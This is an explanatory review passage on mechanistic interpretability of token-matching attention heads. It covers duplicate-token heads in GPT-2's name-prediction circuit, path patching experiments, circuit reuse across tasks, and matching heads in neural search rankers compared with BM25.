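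The eigenvalues of a matrix add up to its trace, so this test has a similar weakness. Elhage and colleagues warn that a matrix with only positive eigenvalues can still lower the score of some tokens with themselves. The following matrix does this to the four tokens from before:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix}3 & -8\\ 0 & 3\end{pmatrix}$$

Both eigenvalues are 3 and the trace is again 6, but "photo" scores −2 with its own copy while "dog" scores 14.

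A large trace can also occur without repeated tokens. *Mimetic Initialization of Self-Attention Layers* (2023) found that many QK matrices in a small image model had a noticeably positive diagonal. The model's inputs are image patches, which are rarely identical, so the positive diagonals more likely reflect attention between similar patches.

#### The test on ranking models

The most direct test of the trace argument comes from cross-encoders, ranking models that read a query and a document together. *Understanding Matching Mechanisms in Cross-Encoders* (Vast, Van Cooten and colleagues, 2025) applied the argument to MonoBERT, a cross-encoder based on BERT, and a 2026 study by Vast and colleagues extended it to another model.

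They split the vector of each query token into a part $\bar q$ that all query tokens share, a part *x* for its own meaning, and a remainder. They did the same for document tokens, with $\bar d$ and *y*. If the terms that mix these parts are small, the score is approximately

$$\bar q^\top W \bar d + x^\top W y$$

The first term depends only on which part of the input the tokens are in, and the second on whether they match. A head that matches query tokens to document tokens should therefore favour attention between the query and the document over attention within either one, and its QK matrix should give high scores to similar *x* and *y*.

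To test the second condition, they used the singular value decomposition, which writes *W* as a sum of simple comparisons:

$$W = \sum_k \sigma_k u_k v_k^\top$$

Each term compares direction $u_k$ in one token's vector with direction $v_k$ in the other's, with strength $\sigma_k$. If $u_k$ and $v_k$ are the same, the term compares the same feature in both tokens. They measured how well the directions match by calculating $\sum_k \sigma_k\, u_k \cdot v_k$, which equals the trace of *W* because the trace of $u_k v_k^\top$ is $u_k \cdot v_k$.

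Most of the heads whose attention had matched tokens between query and document met both conditions. They favoured attention between the query and the document, and their left and right singular vectors were more closely aligned than those of other heads. Some matching heads did not fit the hypothesis, and Vast and colleagues conclude that it needs more work.

The first condition also solves the problem of the token's own position. A head that lowers scores between tokens in the same part of the input also lowers each token's score with itself. The query's "photo" can then attend to the document's "photo" instead of itself. Such a head would also attend less to repeats within the document.

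The correct formula for this condition depends on which side of $W$ the attending token is on. Both papers test whether $\bar q^\top W \bar d - \bar d^\top W \bar d$ is positive. The 2025 paper defines its matrix with the attending token on the right, so the formula compares a document token's attention to a query token with its attention to a document token. The 2026 paper puts the attending token on the left but keeps the formula, which then compares a query token's attention to a document token with a document token's. Those two scores are in different rows of the attention matrix, so the softmax normalizes them separately. If the calculation follows the printed definition, this mismatch could explain some of the exceptions.

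The trace could explain others because it grows with the overall size of the weights, so a head with large weights can have a higher trace than a better-aligned head with small ones. Dividing by $\sum_k \sigma_k$ would remove this effect and give a value between −1 and 1. The last two-dimensional matrix above would then score 0.6, and the other two would score 1. But one of those two fails to match "dog", so the corrected measure would still miss some problems.

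A head may also use only a few of its 64 directions for matching. The 2025 paper suggests that matching occupies a subspace of the QK matrix, and negative contributions from the other directions could cancel that subspace's positive contribution to the trace. Calculating tr(*W*Σ) from the vectors that reach the head would give each direction the weight it has in practice. If the exceptions still had low values, the trace argument would not fully explain how those heads match tokens.

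## Intervening on matching heads in language models

Researchers have long disagreed about how much attention weights explain a model's output. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested text classifiers built mainly on recurrent networks, an older design that processes words in sequence. The attention weights agreed only weakly with other measures of which words mattered, and the researchers could often shift the attention to very different words with almost no change in the prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the first result but objected to the second, because Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights separately for each text without showing that any trained model would produce them. When Wiegreffe and Pinter trained whole models to attend elsewhere and still make the same predictions, the attention shifted less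 than it had in Jain and Wallace's tests. *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023) described the debate as unlikely to end soon. More recently, *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026) found that in a model trained on a number theory problem, the input with the largest effect on the output received almost no attention.

A more direct test is to change what a head outputs and measure the effect on the prediction. Wang and colleagues did this for duplicate-token heads when they studied how GPT-2 small continues sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to".

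### The route from "John" to "Mary"

For each possible next token, the model computes a score called a logit, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Wang and colleagues measured performance by the logit difference, which is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". The difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences with varying names, places and objects, so the correct name was typically about 35 times as likely as the other one. The correct name had the higher logit in 99.3% of the sentences.

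One way to solve the task is to list the names, drop the one that occurs twice and output the one that remains. The researchers found 26 heads that together do roughly this. The main route has three steps:

1. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John" and add information about the repeat to the vector at the second.
2. At the final "to", inhibition heads attend to the second "John" and copy this information to the position of "to".
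3. Also at "to", name-mover heads attend to the earlier names and raise the logit of whichever name they attend to. The inhibition heads' output changes the name-mover heads' queries so that they attend less to "John". On average, 59% of their attention goes to "Mary".

The duplicate-token heads therefore affect the prediction only indirectly, by steering other heads away from "John". *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) suggests why the task needs more than one head. A single-head model trained on a simplified version of the task could copy a name but could not also select the right one. It attended about equally to both names and gave each a probability of about 0.5.

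### Path patching

Removing a duplicate-token head would show whether it matters, but not whether it matters because of the inhibition heads. Path patching measures one route at a time. It needs a second sentence that lacks the information in question, and Wang and colleagues used the same sentence with three unrelated names, such as "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Peter gave a drink to". To test the route from head 3.0 to the inhibition heads' values, the method takes four runs of the model:

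1. Run the new sentence and store the output of every head.
2. Run the original sentence and store the same outputs.
3. Run the original sentence again, but give head 3.0 its output from the new sentence at the position of the second "John". Hold all other heads at their original outputs, and record the values that the inhibition heads would now compute.
4. Run the original sentence once more, replacing only the inhibition heads' values with the recorded ones. Let everything after them respond normally, and measure the logit difference.

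If the logit difference falls, the route carries information that the model uses. The third run isolates the route by holding the other heads fixed. Otherwise, head 3.0 could also influence the inhibition heads through an induction head in a layer between them. The feed-forward layers, which process each position separately between the attention layers, are not held fixed, so the route may pass through them.

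Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. They patched routes to the logits and found the name-mover heads, then patched routes to those heads' queries and found four inhibition heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10). Patching routes to the inhibition heads' values revealed four more heads. Two were the duplicate-token heads 0.1 and 3.0. The other two were the induction heads 5.5 and 6.9, which attend from the second "John" to the token after the first. When the researchers instead patched the route from heads 0.1 and 3.0 to the inhibition heads' *keys*, the effect reversed, so the same head can help or hurt depending on the route.

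Choosing heads by attention score alone would have given a different list. The 26 heads include head 0.10, which fails the duplicate-score test on random tokens, but not head 0.5, which has the highest score in the model on that test.

### Where the copy is, and which name it is

Wang and colleagues distinguish two kinds of information that the duplicate-token heads could pass on. The token signal is the repeated name itself, which would let the name-mover heads avoid attending to "John" wherever it occurs. The position signal is the position of the earlier copy, which would let them avoid attending to that position whatever name is there.

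To separate them, the researchers replaced heads' outputs with the same heads' outputs on altered sentences. Swapping the first two names gives "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", which keeps the repeated name but moves its first copy. Replacing both names throughout changes the repeated name but keeps its positions. The table shows the logit difference after they replaced the inhibition heads' outputs this way.

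| Name in the altered sentence | First copy in the same place | First copy in the other place |
|---|---|---|
| "John" is repeated | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| An unrelated name is repeated | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| "Mary" is repeated | 1.77 | −3.16 |

A negative number means that the model now prefers "John", the wrong answer. Moving the first copy was enough to cause this, while changing the name never was. The results fit a simple sum:

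$$\text{logit difference} \approx 2.31\,p + 0.99\,t$$

Here *p* is 1 for the original position and −1 for the other, and *t* is 1 for the original name, 0 for an unrelated name and −1 for "Mary". Position therefore accounts for about 70% of the combined effect.

They then replaced the outputs of the duplicate-token and induction heads. Replacements that changed the position signal produced at least 88% of the drop caused by patching the inhibition heads, while outputs from a sentence with a different repeated name at the same position produced less than 8%. So these heads pass on the earlier copy's position much more than its identity. The inhibition heads probably get the name directly from the second "John", since they attend to it and its vector contains the name.

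The position seems to be relative, as in "six tokens back". Adding text at the start of the sentence moved both copies of "John" but kept the distance between them, and the logit difference hardly changed (from 3.56 to 3.57). This agrees with the earlier evidence from the weights that head 0.5 passes on the approximate distance to a copy.

The researchers patched duplicate-token and induction heads together, so the 88% figure does not show how much of the position signal comes from the duplicate-token heads alone.

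### Repeating "Mary" as well

If the model finds the answer by avoiding the repeated name, repeating both names should cause more errors. Wang and colleagues tested this by inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the one in which John gives something away. As a control, they inserted the same kind of sentence about John.

| Sentences | Logit difference | "John" ahead of "Mary" |
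|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | 0.7% |
| Extra sentence about John | 3.64 | 0.4% |
| Extra sentence about Mary | 1.23 | 23.4% |

The control shows that the extra length was not the problem. The prediction was a real test of the explanation, though the researchers point out that someone could have thought of such sentences without knowing about the heads.

The model still preferred the right name about three quarters of the time, which the procedure of dropping repeated names does not explain. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) investigated these sentences further in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They first ran the 26 heads in isolation, replacing the rest of the model's attention with average values. On sentences that repeat both names, the isolated heads did better than the whole model, with a logit difference of 2.72 against 2.12.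 When "Mary" occurred three times, the gap was wider, at 3.17 against 1.23.

This was an artefact of the ablation. The original analysis had kept only the routes identified as important, and the only route into the duplicate-token heads started at the second "John", so the second "Mary" could not interfere with the isolated heads. In the whole model, head 3.0 responds about equally to both repeats. When Nainani and colleagues restored the routes from the second "Mary", the logit difference of the isolated heads fell to 1.62, below the whole model's.

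Their own search for the heads behind these harder sentences found the same 26, so the model does not switch to another mechanism. It still tends to choose correctly, perhaps partly because two inhibition heads, 7.3 and 7.9, attend much more to the second "John" than to the second "Mary". The model also does better when "Mary" is the first name in the text, and head 2.2, a previous-token head, responds more strongly to whichever name comes first.

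### How much depends on the duplicate-token heads

Induction heads do part of the same job as duplicate-token heads, but neither group could fully replace the other in ablations by Wang and colleagues. With all 26 heads in place and the rest of the attention averaged out, the logit difference is about 3.1. Removing the three duplicate-token heads (0.1, 0.10 and 3.0) lowers it to 0.60, and removing four induction heads instead lowers it to 0.97.

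Keeping one duplicate-token head and removing the other two gives 1.90 for head 0.1, 1.66 for head 0.10 and 1.05 for head 3.0. Head 3.0 helps least, although it is by far the strongest matcher of the three on random tokens. A duplicate score is therefore a poor guide to how much a head contributes to a particular task. The comparison is imperfect because heads 0.1 and 0.10 are in the first layer, so their outputs can reach more later heads.

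These ablations have the same weakness as the one that gave a misleading result in the test with two repeated names, because they test the isolated heads without the rest of the model, which can contribute a lot. When Wang and colleagues removed the three main name-mover heads from the whole model, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads compensated. They also searched for sets of heads whose removal affects the isolated heads and the whole model differently. For one set, the two effects differed by 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference, which shows that their explanation is incomplete.

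It also leaves out the feed-forward layers. Removing all but the first makes the model prefer the wrong name, and the researchers did not work out what these layers contribute.

### When repetition promotes a token

A head that detects repeated tokens should be useful for more than avoiding them. In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) looked for another use in GPT-2 medium, which is larger than GPT-2 small. They first repeated the analysis of the name task and found the same types of heads.

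Their second task lists three coloured objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, then asks for the colour of one. If the question is about the pencil, "pencil" occurs twice, and the repeat identifies the right answer instead of the wrong one.

Path patching revealed a similar route. At the second "pencil", duplicate-token heads such as 6.4 attend to the first "pencil", and induction heads such as 9.3 attend to the token after it. At the end of the prompt, content-gatherer heads attend to the second "pencil" and pass on information about it. Mover heads then attend to the colours and copy one. The content-gatherer heads take the place of the inhibition heads, but their output directs attention towards an answer rather than away from one.

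Of the 32 heads that are most important for at least one of the two tasks, 25 (78%) are important for both. Three inhibition heads and a head that lowers the logit of the wrong name matter only for the names task, and the three content-gatherer heads matter only for the other task. The exact percentage depends on the threshold for importance, which the researchers set at the top 2% of heads. Tasks do not always overlap this much. A third task, choosing a plausible end year for an event, shares only three or four of its 18 components with these two.

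The colour task gives weaker evidence for reuse of duplicate-token heads than the name task does, in one respect. Merullo and colleagues patched the colour task by changing which object the question is about. This changes both the repeated word and the position of its earlier copy, so the result does not show which of the two the heads pass on.

On the colour task, GPT-2 medium always names one of the three colours, but it picks the right one only 49.6% of the time. When the researchers blocked the content-gatherer heads' attention to the relevant words in the question, accuracy fell to 35%, which is about chance. Blocking randomly chosen heads in the same layers had almost no effect.

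The inhibition heads are active in this task, but they spread their attention over all the colours. Merullo and colleagues forced them, and the head that lowers a wrong name's logit, to attend only to the two wrong colours. Accuracy rose to 93.7%, and the mover heads attended less to the wrong colours, as expected from the name task. This shows that the inhibition heads affect the mover heads in the same way in both tasks. It is weaker evidence about the matching heads, since the intervention bypasses them. The intervention also requires knowing the answer, so it is not a practical way to improve the model.

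### The signal between two heads

*Talking Heads*, a 2024 paper by the same three researchers, looked for the connection between duplicate-token and inhibition heads in the weights of GPT-2 small. The starting point was a composition score, which measures how strongly a later head responds to what an earlier one writes:

$$CS = \frac{\lVert BA\rVert}{\lVert B\rVert\,\lVert A\rVert}$$

*A* is the earlier head's OV matrix, *B* is the later head's, and the double bars stand for the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. For whole matrices, this score was too noisy to be useful, and heads known to interact often scored no higher than random pairs.

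The researchers then used the singular value decomposition to split head 3.0's OV matrix into 64 components, each writing along a single direction *u*. For a single component, the score reduces to ‖*Bu*‖/‖*B*‖, so it depends only on how strongly the later head responds to that direction. When the later head was an inhibition head, two components scored far higher than the rest. On random tokens, the same two directions separated repeated tokens from new ones fairly well.

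An intervention supported this reading. Adding a vector made from the two directions at the position of "Mary" or the first "John", just before the inhibition heads, changed which name the name-mover head 9.9 avoided. Adding random directions did not. Scaling a single component of inhibition head 8.10 one way suppressed the first name, and scaling it the other way suppressed the second, whatever the names were. This is strong independent evidence for the position signal, because the researchers set the signal directly instead of copying it from another sentence.

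*Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (Franco and Crovella, 2024) also found that heads in GPT-2 small communicate through a few such components on the name task. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) refines this kind of tracing to identify which earlier signals cause a head to attend from one particular token to another.

### Larger and newer models

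Most of this evidence comes from GPT-2 small, released in 2019. Later work has extended parts of it, but not the findings about duplicate-token heads. *Talking Heads* found an inhibition head and a name-mover head in Pythia-160m, a model of about the same size, connected as they are in GPT-2. The strong connection it reports into the inhibition head comes from an induction head, so the balance between induction heads and duplicate-token heads in detecting repeats may differ between models.

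*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, includes the name task for four models. GPT-2 small gave the right name 92% of the time, Qwen-2.5 0.5B 99%, Gemma-2 2B 83% and Llama-3.1 8B 71%. The best methods found sets of connections that closely reproduced each model's behaviour, but the benchmark does not sort heads by function. Its experiments on the position and token signals covered only the known heads in GPT-2 small.

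Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, removed heads from Pythia and Qwen2.5 models with up to 7 billion parameters. On the name task, removing one head was enough to do at least 80% of the possible damage in every Qwen2.5 model, while the Pythia models required removing two to five. In the two larger Qwen2.5 models, that head was in layer 0, where a duplicate-token head could plausibly be.

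However, a simpler explanation is that these models probably need layer 0 for almost everything. Several heads in a Qwen2.5 layer share the same values, so removing one set of values disables all of those heads. Removing the layer-0 heads also cut the models' accuracy by more than 90% on factual questions such as the capital of France, which do not depend on detecting a repeated name. Venkatesh compared the critical head with a random one from the middle layers, which does not rule out this explanation, and did not test whether the critical head matches tokens.

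*How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) used path patching on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, so model size does not explain the lack of a direct replication. Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct would be an obvious place to start, because several of its heads match random tokens strongly and nobody has yet shown what the model uses them for.

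## Matching heads in search ranking models

A document that repeats the words of a query is more likely to be relevant, so a search ranking model should benefit from detecting the repeats. Before looking for a matching head, researchers can also predict that adding a query word to a document should make the head respond and raise the document's score. But in the name task, they had to work out what the duplicate-token heads were for after finding them.

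### BM25

Search engines counted matching words long before they used neural networks. BM25, the classic ranking formula, gives a document *d* the following score for a query *q*:

$$\sum_{t\in q} IDF(t)\cdot\frac{TF(t,d)\,(k_1+1)}{TF(t,d)+k_1\left(1-b+b\,\frac{|d|}{L}\right)}$$

*TF*, the term frequency, is the number of times the word *t* occurs in the document. *IDF*, the inverse document frequency, is high for words that occur in few documents. |*d*| is the document's length and *L* is the average length in the collection. The settings $k_1$ and *b* control how much repetition and length matter.

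Suppose someone searches a million documents for "the photo". "The" occurs in 950,000 of them and "photo" in 10,000. A simple version of inverse document frequency divides the total number of documents by the number that contain the word, then takes the natural logarithm. This gives 0.05 for "the" and 4.6 for "photo", so a match on "photo" counts about 90 times as much.

The fraction in the formula saturates, so each further occurrence of a word adds less. With the common settings $k_1$ = 0.9 and *b* = 0.4, and a document of average length, the fraction equals 1 for one occurrence, 1.31 for two, 1.55 for four and 1.74 for ten, and it never exceeds 1.9. Two occurrences of "photo" therefore add 6.0 to the document's score, while four occurrences of "the" add 0.08. In a document twice the average length, the fraction for one occurrence is 0.84 instead of 1.

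Retrieval researchers have written these properties as axioms, or rules that a good ranking should follow. Researchers can turn each axiom into an experiment on a neural model by changing one thing about a document, checking that the score moves in the expected direction, and finding the components responsible.

### Repeated words in a retriever

Chen, Merullo and Eickhoff (2024), in *Axiomatic Causal Interventions for Reverse Engineering Relevance Computation in Neural Retrieval Models*, tested the term-frequency axiom, which states that if two documents have the same length, the one with more occurrences of a query word should score higher. They used TAS-B, a model with 6 layers of 12 heads, built on a smaller version of BERT. TAS-B converts the query and the document into vectors separately, then compares them. So a search engine can prepare the document vectors in advance, but no head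 can attend from a query to a document. A matching-token head in TAS-B can only detect that a word repeats within the document, regardless of the query.

For the query "average snowfall nyc", the researchers made two copies of a document about snow in New York. They added "snowfall" to the end of one and the filler word "a" to the other, so that both had the same length. They then used activation patching, which meant running the model on both versions and running it again on the filler version with one head's output replaced by its output from the "snowfall" version. They measured how much of the score difference between the two versions this restored, from 0 for no effect to 1 for the whole difference. The result includes the head's effects through all later parts of the model, whereas path patching isolates a particular route.

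The study used 100 queries with 100 documents each. The queries were chosen from about 6,800 because adding a query word changed their scores the most. A word picked at random might be "the", which would hardly affect the score and leave nothing to trace. The choice is reasonable, but the results therefore describe queries for which term frequency matters unusually much.

Heads 0.9, 1.6, 2.3 and 3.8 stood out among the 72. Patching these four restored more than the full difference in score. In heads 0.9 and 1.6, the added word attended mostly to its other occurrences in the document, and those occurrences attended back to it. Chen and colleagues call these two "duplicate token heads", after the heads in GPT-2. Heads 2.3 and 3.8 did not attend to duplicates. The researchers suggest that these later heads combine the signal from the first two into a broader estimate of relevance, but they did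 not use path patching to test this connection.

The four heads had a large effect on the most relevant tenth of the documents and almost none on the least relevant tenth, although every document contained at least one query word. The heads therefore seem to amplify other signs of relevance. In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues replaced every occurrence of a query word with filler, and no head stood out. This tests repetition differently from the first experiment because it removes the word itself as well as its repeats.

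The added word carried all of the signal when it came at the beginning, but earlier occurrences of the same word carried part of it when the added word came at the end. The documents in the training data start with their titles, so the model may have learned to give more weight to early words.

Two reproductions followed. *Interpreting Multilingual and Document-Length Sensitive Relevance Computations in Neural Retrieval Models* (Savolainen, Amjad and Petcu, 2025) repeated the key experiments, confirmed that the model encodes information about query terms, and applied the method to Spanish and Chinese data. *Reproducing and Extending Causal Insights Into Term Frequency Computation in Neural Rankers* (2025) extended the search to another axiom and found a group of heads that encode it.

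### From a matching word to a score

A cross-encoder reads the query and the document together, so its heads can match the two directly. The final version of the study that found 13 matching heads, by Lu, Chen and Eickhoff (2025), in *Pathway to Relevance*, traces the route from a matching word to the score. The model is a small cross-encoder called MiniLM, with 12 layers of 12 heads. The researchers made pairs of documents that differ in one respect:

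| What the pair tests | Original document | Changed document |
|---|---|---|
| Term frequency | "Quebec is a small city in Canada." | Adds "Quebec." |
| Semantic match | "Quebec is a small city in Canada." | Adds "Toronto." |
| Saturation | "It is in Canada. It is fun." | Replaces "It" with "Quebec", one sentence at a time |
| Document length | "Quebec is in Canada." | Adds sentences about unrelated subjects |

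To choose the word for a semantic match, they asked a language model for 20 candidates and took the one whose embedding was closest to the query word's. As "Toronto" shows, the result can be a related word instead of a true synonym.

They used path patching on the first two kinds of pair, starting from the score and working backwards. In the order in which the model computes them, the steps are:

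1. The 13 matching heads, in layers 0 to 8, attend from each query token to identical or similar tokens in the document. This adds information about the match to the query token's vector.
2. In heads 8.10 and 9.11, the query tokens attend to the one or two rarest words in the query, which spreads information about those words' matches across the whole query.
3. In heads 10.1, 10.4, 10.7 and 10.10, the start marker attends to the query tokens and collects the information. Head 10.1 favours rare words and head 10.10 favours common ones.
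4. A classifier turns the start marker's vector into the relevance score.

The matching heads get most of their input directly from the token embeddings, so they come first in the route. As in the name task, they affect the output through other heads, but here their signal raises a score.

The model processes exact and semantic matches with nearly the same components. For the last step before the classifier, the effects of patching each head on exact-match pairs had a 0.99 correlation with the effects on semantic-match pairs. The main heads at that step had larger effects for exact matches, so the model may give exact matches more weight.

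Lu and colleagues also measured the correlation between a head's attention from a query token to a document token and the similarity of the two tokens. The correlation averaged 0.500 for the matching heads and 0.132 for the others. This shows that the 13 heads differ from the rest, but it is weaker evidence that they match meanings. Identical tokens have the highest possible similarity, so a head that matched only identical tokens would also have a positive correlation. Repeating the measurement without identical pairs would test for semantic matching. The path-patching results for words like "Toronto" are better evidence of semantic matching, because the added word has no exact copy in the query.

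To test whether the model depends on the 13 heads, the researchers replaced the heads' outputs with averages. The mean score of documents with an added query word fell from 5.146 to −4.394, or from 99% to about 1% when converted to probabilities with the sigmoid function. For documents with an added related word, the mean score fell from −1.998 to −4.611, or from 12% to about 1%. The second drop is smaller, but those scores started lower. After this ablation, the two groups had almost the same score, so the model had lost most of its ability to distinguish an exact match from a related word.

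The paper does not compare this with removing 13 other heads. Since 13 is 9% of the model's heads, part of the drop could come from removing that many heads, regardless of which ones. The path-patching results make it unlikely that this explains the whole drop.

### Saturation and document length

When Lu and colleagues replaced one "It" after another with a query word, attention to that word in most of the matching heads rose sharply at its first occurrence and then only slightly with each further copy. In a separate patching experiment, the signal from most of these heads also grew with the number of copies, so they pass on more than whether a match exists.

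A matching head doesn't need to learn saturation as a separate skill, because the softmax already produces it. For a few copies *m* among *n* tokens, with a score gap of *g* over the rest, the copies' share of the attention is approximately

$$\frac{m}{m+n\,e^{-g}}$$

With *b* = 1, and without the constant $k_1$ + 1, the fraction in BM25 is

$$\frac{TF}{TF+\frac{k_1}{L}\,|d|}$$

The two expressions have the same form, with a denominator equal to the number of matches plus a term proportional to length. A head with a fixed gap would therefore produce BM25's saturation and its penalty for long documents. This comparison is not from Lu and colleagues. The heads do resemble BM25, but some of the resemblance would occur in any strong matching head.

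The measurements support saturation more clearly than the length penalty. According to the paper's main text, attention to the matching word falls as irrelevant sentences are added, as the formula predicts. But according to its appendix, attention to both matching and non-matching document tokens rises, even though the relevance score falls. Both accounts describe the same experiment, so it is unclear how these heads respond to length.

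### How much of the score the matches explain

The model stores inverse document frequency separately from the matching heads. Lu and colleagues found that the largest component of the embedding matrix assigns each vocabulary entry a number, which has a correlation of −0.71 with the word's inverse document frequency. They changed this number for one query word and tested the model on documents that repeat a single word, such as "computer computer computer". Making "computer" count as rarer raised the score of that document more than the score of one that repeats "science". The attention of the matching heads had a correlation of only 0.14 with these numbers. So the heads mostly detect matches, and other components determine how much each match adds to the score.

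The researchers then tried to predict the ranker's scores from these parts. For each query token, their linear model uses the rarity number, the token's total attention to the document in the 13 matching heads, and the product of the two. They first tested this on five-token queries from the ranker's training dataset, where the predictions had a correlation of 0.82 with the ranker's scores. A larger test covered 278,194 query-document pairs from 12 other datasets, with a separate linear model for each query length up to 22 tokens.

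The table shows the results of the larger test. Its last row uses nDCG@10, a measure of ranking quality that is highest when the most relevant documents come first among the top ten.

| Measure | Linear model | BM25 |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the ranker's scores (median) | 0.84 | 0.46 |
| Correlation with the ranker's order (median) | 0.76 | 0.46 |
| nDCG@10 (mean) | 0.45 | 0.53 |

The linear model accounts for about 71% of the variation in the ranker's scores (the squared correlation), compared with 21% for BM25. A linear model with random inputs had a correlation of almost zero.

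This is good evidence that the 13 heads carry much of the information behind the score. It doesn't show that all of this information is about matching tokens, because the model counts a query token's attention to every document token, including ones that don't match. Running the same regression with 13 other heads would be a stricter control than random inputs.

The comparison with BM25 also gives the linear model an advantage. The researchers fitted the linear model to the ranker's scores using the ranker's own attention, while BM25 has only two settings and no access to the ranker. BM25 also chose the ten candidate documents for each query, which narrows the range of its scores and may lower its correlation.

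The last row of the table shows that reproducing a ranker's scores is different from ranking well. BM25 ordered the documents better than the linear model and slightly better than the cross-encoder itself, which had a mean of 0.51.

### A measure without self-attention

Lu and colleagues studied one model, which Vast and colleagues compared with two larger cross-encoders, MonoBERT-base and MonoBERT-large. They used 226 web-search queries from the domain the models were trained on and six datasets from other domains, including finance, medicine and news. For each query, they compared relevant documents, hard negatives and easy negatives. Hard negatives are irrelevant documents that a search system might still retrieve, often because they share words with the query. Easy negatives are random documents.

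One of their measures is the share of query-to-document attention that goes to identical tokens. For a query token at position *i*, with *D* as the set of document positions, it is

$$S_i=\frac{\sum_{j\in D}\alpha_{i,j}\cdot \mathbb{1}_{x_j=x_i}}{\sum_{j\in D}\alpha_{i,j}}$$

They calculated the same share in the other direction, from document to query, and subtracted the value for irrelevant documents from the value for relevant ones.

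This avoids two weaknesses of the global relevance score (GR). A query token and a document token are never at the same position, so a token's attention to itself isn't counted. The divisor is the attention to the document, so attention to separators or to the rest of the query doesn't lower the result.

Suppose the query is "photo" and the document is the ten-token sentence "the photo shows the dog and the photo is old". If the query token gives 60% of its attention to a separator, 10% to itself and 30% to the document, including 24% to the two "photo" tokens, then the matching share of its document attention is 0.24/0.30, or 80%. Under GR as printed, this token would contribute 34%, because GR includes the token's attention to itself and measures the share of all its attention.

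The measure has two weaknesses. It can be high for a head that gives the document almost no attention, as long as the little it gives goes to matching tokens. It also depends partly on how many query words the document contains, and relevant documents contain more of them. In the example, a head that attends uniformly to the document has a share of 20%, but its share would be zero for a document without "photo", so it would appear to detect relevance. Subtracting the share for uniform attention would correct this second problem.

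Vast and colleagues reduced both problems by combining the share of attention on identical tokens with two other measures. The first is the largest attention weight that a query token gives to any document token, which is small if the head ignores the document. The second is entropy, which is low when the attention goes to only a few tokens. Entropy also falls if the head attends less to the document overall, so it is informative only alongside the largest weight. A head counts as detecting matches if its largest weight is higher and its entropy is lower for relevant documents. The share of attention on identical tokens indicates whether those matches are exact or semantic.

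### Exact matches first, semantic matches later

All three models had heads of both kinds. The table lists the clearest examples.

| Model | Parameters | Layers × heads | Exact-match heads | Semantic-match heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM | 33 million | 12 × 12 | 4.9, 7.9 | 9.2 |
| MonoBERT-base | 110 million | 12 × 12 | 3.0, 4.3 | 8.2, 9.9 |
| MonoBERT-large | 340 million | 24 × 16 | 11.13, 15.13 | 15.9, 17.9 |

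The exact-match heads are generally in earlier layers, both on web search and on the other datasets. The boundary is not sharp, since layer 15 of MonoBERT-large has one head of each kind. In most heads, if the query's tokens attended strongly to matches in the document, the document's tokens also attended strongly to the query.

Vast and colleagues assigned the label "semantic" by elimination. It covers heads that concentrate on particular document tokens when the document is relevant, but where those tokens are not identical to the query's. The tokens could be synonyms, but they could also be other forms of the same word, such as "photos" for "photo", which BM25 would usually treat as the same word after preprocessing. The researchers note that their definition therefore undercounts word matches.

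A head labeled "exact-match" can also attend to tokens that are only similar. Head 4.9 in MiniLM is one of the clearest exact-match heads in the table, and Lu and colleagues use it as an example of a head that attends strongly to duplicates and mildly to similar tokens.

An intervention supports the order of the two kinds of matching. Vast and colleagues prevented document tokens from attending to one another, starting at the first layer and extending the block one layer at a time. This should impair semantic matching, which depends on context, while exact matching can use the embeddings alone. Ranking quality held up until the block reached about layer 7 in MiniLM and layer 9 in MonoBERT-large, and declined somewhat earlier in MonoBERT-base. Even with the block in every layer, all three models ranked documents far better than chance. Exact matching could explain this, although document tokens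 could still exchange some information through the query.

The models may not need to match in both directions. In a shorter study of MonoBERT, Vast and colleagues stopped query tokens from attending to the document in every layer, and nDCG@10 fell only from 0.81 to 0.80. Stopping document tokens from attending to the query lowered it to 0.79, compared with 0.48 for a random ranking. Since most heads match in both directions, one direction can probably compensate for the loss of the other. An experiment that removes only one direction could therefore make matching look unimportant.

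### Do the important heads match tokens?

Vast and colleagues used integrated gradients to estimate each head's importance. This method starts from a neutral input, here one with padding in place of part of the text, and gradually changes it into the real one, adding up how much each component contributes to the change in the output. They applied it to the difference between a relevant and an irrelevant document's scores, so a head counted as important if it helped to tell the two documents apart.

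Eight of the ten most important heads in MiniLM are among the 13 matching heads that Lu and colleagues found by path patching. If the two lists were unrelated, we would expect an overlap of about one head. Six of the eight also stood out in the attention measures, but heads 3.1 and 6.5 did not, so we would have missed them if we had used attention alone.

The agreement is convincing for MiniLM because the two groups used such different methods. The agreement is weaker in the other models. Only five of the ten most important heads in MonoBERT-large stood out in the attention measures, and four in MonoBERT-base. Two of those four, heads 9.11 and 10.3, responded more to irrelevant documents than to relevant ones.

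### Misleading word overlap

Replacing the easy negatives with hard ones makes the comparison more demanding, because both documents now tend to contain query words. The differences shrank in all three models. Heads 4.9 and 7.9 in MiniLM and heads 4.3 and 8.2 in MonoBERT-base still stood out, but heads 11.13 and 15.13 in MonoBERT-large no longer did.

Vast and colleagues conclude that word overlap in irrelevant documents more easily misleads the heads in the largest model, MonoBERT-large. But a pure matching-token head should respond to a shared word such as "photo" whether or not the document answers the query. By that standard, the heads in MonoBERT-large behave as expected, and the heads that still separate relevant documents from hard negatives may use more than token identity. The result is a weakness only if the rest of the model fails to correct for the overlap. On average, MonoBERT-large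 ranked documents about as well as the other models, with an nDCG@10 of 0.52, the same as MonoBERT-base and close to MiniLM's 0.53.

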